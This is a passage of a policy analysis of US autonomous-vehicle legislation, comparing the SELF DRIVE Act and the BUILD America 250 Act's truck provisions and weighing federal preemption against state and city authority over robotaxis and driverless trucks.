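The bill would give states and the public more data but loosen crash reporting. Companies would report their mileage every quarter for at least five years, so outsiders could calculate crash rates for Tesla and Zoox, which they cannot do now. State agencies would get access to federal crash information, subject to confidentiality rules. But the new national repository would replace the Standing General Order for these vehicles, and the deadline for reporting a serious crash would change from five days to 30 days after the crash or 10 days after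 the company learns of it, whichever is later. Companies would no longer have to report minor crashes.

The bill does not cover remote staff. It would stop federal standards from requiring manual controls in a driverless car, provided a passenger can order the car to stop safely and then get out. This would remove most of the legal difficulty over the Cybercab's missing brake pedal. A separate draft would raise the cap on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year.

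#### What it would displace

A state or city could not prohibit a company, "in whole or in part", from selling an automated vehicle or introducing it into interstate commerce once the company had developed a safety case. States also could not require their own reports on the crashes the repository covers. California could probably no longer require companies to hand over the full text of their federal crash reports. It could probably still require reports on immobilized vehicles and hard braking when no covered crash was involved.

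The February version of the bill added a list of powers that states and cities keep, including traffic law, registration, insurance and congestion management, and it still allows ordinary lawsuits. Sidley's lawyers, writing about the January draft, thought the bill would cut the patchwork of state rules "to tatters", but that states might still be able to regulate vehicles already in use.

The DMV's freeway ban on Waymo appears to be allowed under the bill, because it restricts where existing cars drive and leaves Waymo free to buy more of them. But the DMV imposed the ban through Waymo's permit. If a court decided that requiring a permit was a partial prohibition on introducing the vehicle, the DMV would have no permit to restrict. The bill does not settle that question, and companies and states would spend years in court over it.

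A House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 on February 10 to send the bill to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) showed no further action by early June, and the bill does not appear to have moved since. Some of its deadlines have passed, including the one for creating the repository.

### The truck provisions of the BUILD America 250 Act

H.R. 8870, the BUILD America 250 Act, is a five-year, $580 billion highway bill with a section on automated trucks and buses. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved it 62 to 2 on May 22. The automated vehicle section mostly covers vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so it would leave out nearly all robotaxis.

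| | SELF DRIVE Act | BUILD America 250 Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the safety case must show | No unreasonable risk | At least as safe as a human-driven truck or bus |
| Government approval before use | No | No |
| Crash data | New repository, with mileage | Present federal reporting made permanent |
| Remote staff | Nothing | Licenses, limits on hours, US location |
| Human on board | No requirement | Required for school buses and hazardous cargo |
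| State rules displaced | Bans on vehicles with a safety case, and duplicate crash reports | Only rules the trucking regulator strikes down |

The truck bill sets the harder test, because a company would have to show that its trucks match human drivers, and driverless trucks have driven far too few miles to prove that for fatal crashes. The company would presumably rely on simulation, testing and engineering analysis, and the government would have to decide how much of that evidence to accept. The Transportation Department would have two years to write the standard. Until then, "nothing changes on the road", according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*.

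Remote drivers would need a commercial license, and so would remote assistants who perform part of the driving task. Aurora says its assistants never drive, so it might argue that the rule doesn't apply to them. If it did apply, the company would have to change its schedules. Time spent monitoring a truck would count as driving time, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), so Aurora's 12-hour shifts would exceed the usual 11-hour limit.

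The bill would require remote staff and dispatchers to be in the United States. A new committee, including labor and industry representatives, would advise on how many trucks one remote worker can safely handle. California proposed a ratio but dropped it. The bill would also fund training for drivers and permanently allow warning beacons on the cab.

Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that the bill would only extend an existing power of the federal trucking regulator to automated trucks. The regulator can strike down a state safety rule that is stricter than a federal one if the rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with the federal rule or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. Don Burnette, who runs the trucking company Kodiak, therefore exaggerated when he said the bill would replace the patchwork of state rules, as did a supporter quoted by Rep. Fong's office who called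 it a "unified national standard".

Aurora would have to persuade the regulator to act against California's truck rules, because the company could not sue the state under this provision itself. The regulator has seldom used the provision. The best-known case was in 2018, when it overrode California's meal and rest break rules for truckers. An appeals court upheld that decision partly because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so a similar decision would now be harder to defend in court.

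The full House never voted on the bill. The previous highway law ran out on September 30, and Congress extended it to December 11. A further extension is likely, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*, and would leave the subject to the new Congress that meets on January 3, 2027. Both bills lapse if this Congress ends without passing them.

Democrats will control the new House. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the Washington Democrat expected to lead the transportation committee, helped write the highway bill and has said he won't start from scratch. The truck provisions therefore have a fair chance of returning. The SELF DRIVE Act has a worse chance because it passed a Republican-controlled subcommittee by a single vote.

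### Bills on emergencies and remote staff

Representative Kevin Mullin's *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 10033, is a narrower bill about emergency crews. According to PolicyRisk's *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act*, it would require companies to run a hotline, provide uniform guides for responders, obey notices to keep out of an area, and preserve data. Much of this resembles what California already requires, so the bill would mainly benefit firefighters in states with no such law.

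Mullin announced the bill in July alongside San Francisco's mayor, its fire and police chiefs, and the president of the national group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10033* (2026) lists the bill as referred to two committees. One handles trucking operations and the other handles vehicle safety, so Congress also has trouble separating the two.

Senator Markey's AV Safety Data Act would require NHTSA to collect data on mileage, injuries and unplanned stoppages, according to Sen. Markey's office (2026). Stoppages are the important addition because neither the present order nor the SELF DRIVE Act would cover a robotaxi that only blocks a street. After his inquiry into remote staff, Markey also promised a bill on their location, qualifications and communication delays, with reporting requirements (Sen. Markey's office). No such bill had become law by December.

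### What the Transportation Department plans

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *America Leads* (2026), published on September 3, is the department's strategy for automated vehicles through 2030. The strategy is not legally binding, but existing vehicle standards, recall requirements and the duty to answer NHTSA's questions remain in force.

The most important plan is for binding performance standards that would test whether an ADS can drive competently. NHTSA is still preparing an advance notice, in which it would ask the public what a rule should contain. A proposal, more comments and a final rule would have to follow. Marc Scribner of the Reason Foundation told Reason that people don't yet agree on what the right standard is or how to test for it, so he prefers safety cases for now.

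NHTSA is updating its voluntary 2017 guidance to cover remote staff, software updates, emergency crews and safety management, according to Kara Fischer of the law firm Holland & Knight. The planned guidance would still be voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking any rule. It might still matter in court, where an injured person could cite it as evidence of what a careful company does.

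On June 24, 2026, NHTSA, voting for the United States, joined Europe, China and Japan in adopting a more demanding global regulation on automated driving. The draft NHTSA published in January required a safety management system, a valid safety case and monitoring after deployment. It would take a domestic rule to impose those duties on American companies, but the vote makes it harder to argue that such requirements are impractical.

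The strategy keeps the current division of power between the federal government and the states. It also makes the sensible point that the two can help each other, because a traffic violation recorded by a state may be evidence of a defect that NHTSA should investigate.

### The case for one national rule

A truck from Dallas to Los Angeles crosses four states. Texas, Arizona and California require state authorization for driverless vehicles, whereas New Mexico requires only that companies wanting to test give five days' notice and comply with its traffic laws, according to KANW's *Advocates urge New Mexico lawmakers to enact stricter regulations* (2026). If one state on the route required a human on board, the company would have to pick someone up at the border or carry someone for the whole trip. Either way, the strictest state's rules would largely determine how the truck ran in the others.

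Borders affect robotaxis less, but they can still cut trips short. In November 2026 a committee of the Washington, D.C., council rejected a bill that would have allowed driverless taxis there. If Virginia permits them before Washington does, a robotaxi heading into the city from Arlington will have to drop off its passengers before the Potomac bridges.

Expertise is also scarce. Judging a safety case takes engineers who understand sensors, machine learning and statistics, and New Mexico would struggle to hire a team of them. One competent federal office could review each safety case on behalf of every state. This is the best argument for a national rule, but it doesn't fit the SELF DRIVE Act well, because the federal office might never read the safety case under that act.

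The companies add that complying with fifty sets of state rules is expensive. Tesla and Honda both endorsed a national framework in Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, and the trade group that represents Waymo pushed for the bill despite union opposition, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The companies have a point about crash forms and permits that require the same information in different wording. But Waymo expanded to 15 cities under the current mix of rules, so a large company can evidently bear the cost, though a small one may find it much harder.

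### The case for states and cities

When a robotaxi blocks a fire truck, the city sends someone to move it. Local officials also know about local conditions that a national regulator would have trouble writing into rules. In Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*, D.C. council members mentioned motorcades and protests. Mayor-elect Janeese Lewis George said the city "cannot be a guinea pig", and the service workers' union wanted more time to protect drivers.

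If Waymo's cars would injure as few people in Washington as they do elsewhere, some residents will be hurt because the council waited. The rejected bill was cautious, limiting each company to 200 vehicles. The city would probably have learned more about motorcades from a small, closely watched service than from another year of debate.

The states' best argument is that the federal government has nothing to replace their rules with. California's DMV suspended Cruise and took Waymo off the freeways, and no federal agency did either. Overriding state permits before a federal driving standard exists would replace a working check with a document each company writes about itself.

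Even lawmakers who like the technology accept much of this. Rod Montoya, a Republican state representative in New Mexico, thinks driverless trucks could ease a shortage of truckers, but he told a hearing in October, "We need to put some guardrails." Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* reports that Pennsylvania's House has voted for a one-year study of safety and jobs.

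The Teamsters want states and cities to keep their power, partly because the union has been winning there. At the New Mexico hearing, Daniel Cook of Teamsters Local 492 said automated systems were not ready and described a truck he drove that braked hard after reading a speed limit sign. He also cited an automated truck that hit a concrete barrier in Arizona with two safety drivers aboard. The crash supports his doubts about the software, but it also weakens the union's case for a human in every cab, because the two drivers did not prevent it.

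Safety groups seem to care less about which level of government acts than about whether anyone tests the vehicles before they enter service. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety backed Mullin's federal bill, while critics of the highway bill complained, according to Wilson, that it would speed the arrival of untested vehicles.

States and cities also disagree, and states that object to preemption by Congress are often willing to preempt their own cities. The sponsor of an Ohio bill told News 5 Cleveland that the bill would set statewide rules partly to stop cities from writing their own (*Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations*).

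### Would a national minimum satisfy both sides?

Congress could set a minimum and let states exceed it. New Mexico would get basic protection without hiring engineers, and California could go further.

A federal minimum that states can exceed works well for anything measured on a single scale. If federal law required companies to answer an emergency call within a minute, California could keep its 30-second limit, and a company could meet the shorter limit everywhere. The same goes for insurance, technicians' arrival times and most reporting.

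A federal minimum that states can exceed works badly for rules about how the car drives. Suppose a federal standard required a car to stay where it is after hitting someone, in response to the Cruise crash. A state worried about blocked ambulances might require the car to clear the lane. Neither rule is stricter than the other, and the same software would have to behave differently on each side of a state border. Once federal driving standards exist, they should probably be uniform, as brake standards are.

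A minimum also doesn't resolve the dispute over on-board operators. The Teamsters would say that requiring a human exceeds the minimum, and the companies would say that it bans their business. Congress would have to choose, and could reasonably let a state require a human only until that type of vehicle has passed a federal driving test. This follows the 1966 act, which displaces state standards only where a federal one is in effect. Under the SELF DRIVE Act, a company's own safety case would be enough to displace a state ban before a federal standard is in effect.

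The companies would raise the serious objection that they could wait forever. NHTSA opened a rulemaking on driving competence in 2020 and still has no proposal. A deadline would help only if missing it had consequences. Under the SELF DRIVE Act, if NHTSA missed the deadline for its safety-case rule, it would have to send Congress a report explaining why.

Cities need less authority over robotaxis than some of them ask for. A ride from San Francisco to San Jose passes through or near more than a dozen municipalities, and requiring a separate vehicle permit in each would be unreasonable. But a city could sensibly control where and when robotaxis gather, for example by closing the waterfront to them on July 4. The SELF DRIVE Act would leave congestion management to states and cities, so the obstacle in San Francisco is state law. California already lets emergency officials order robotaxis out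 of an area, and its legislature could extend that power to planned events without waiting for Congress.
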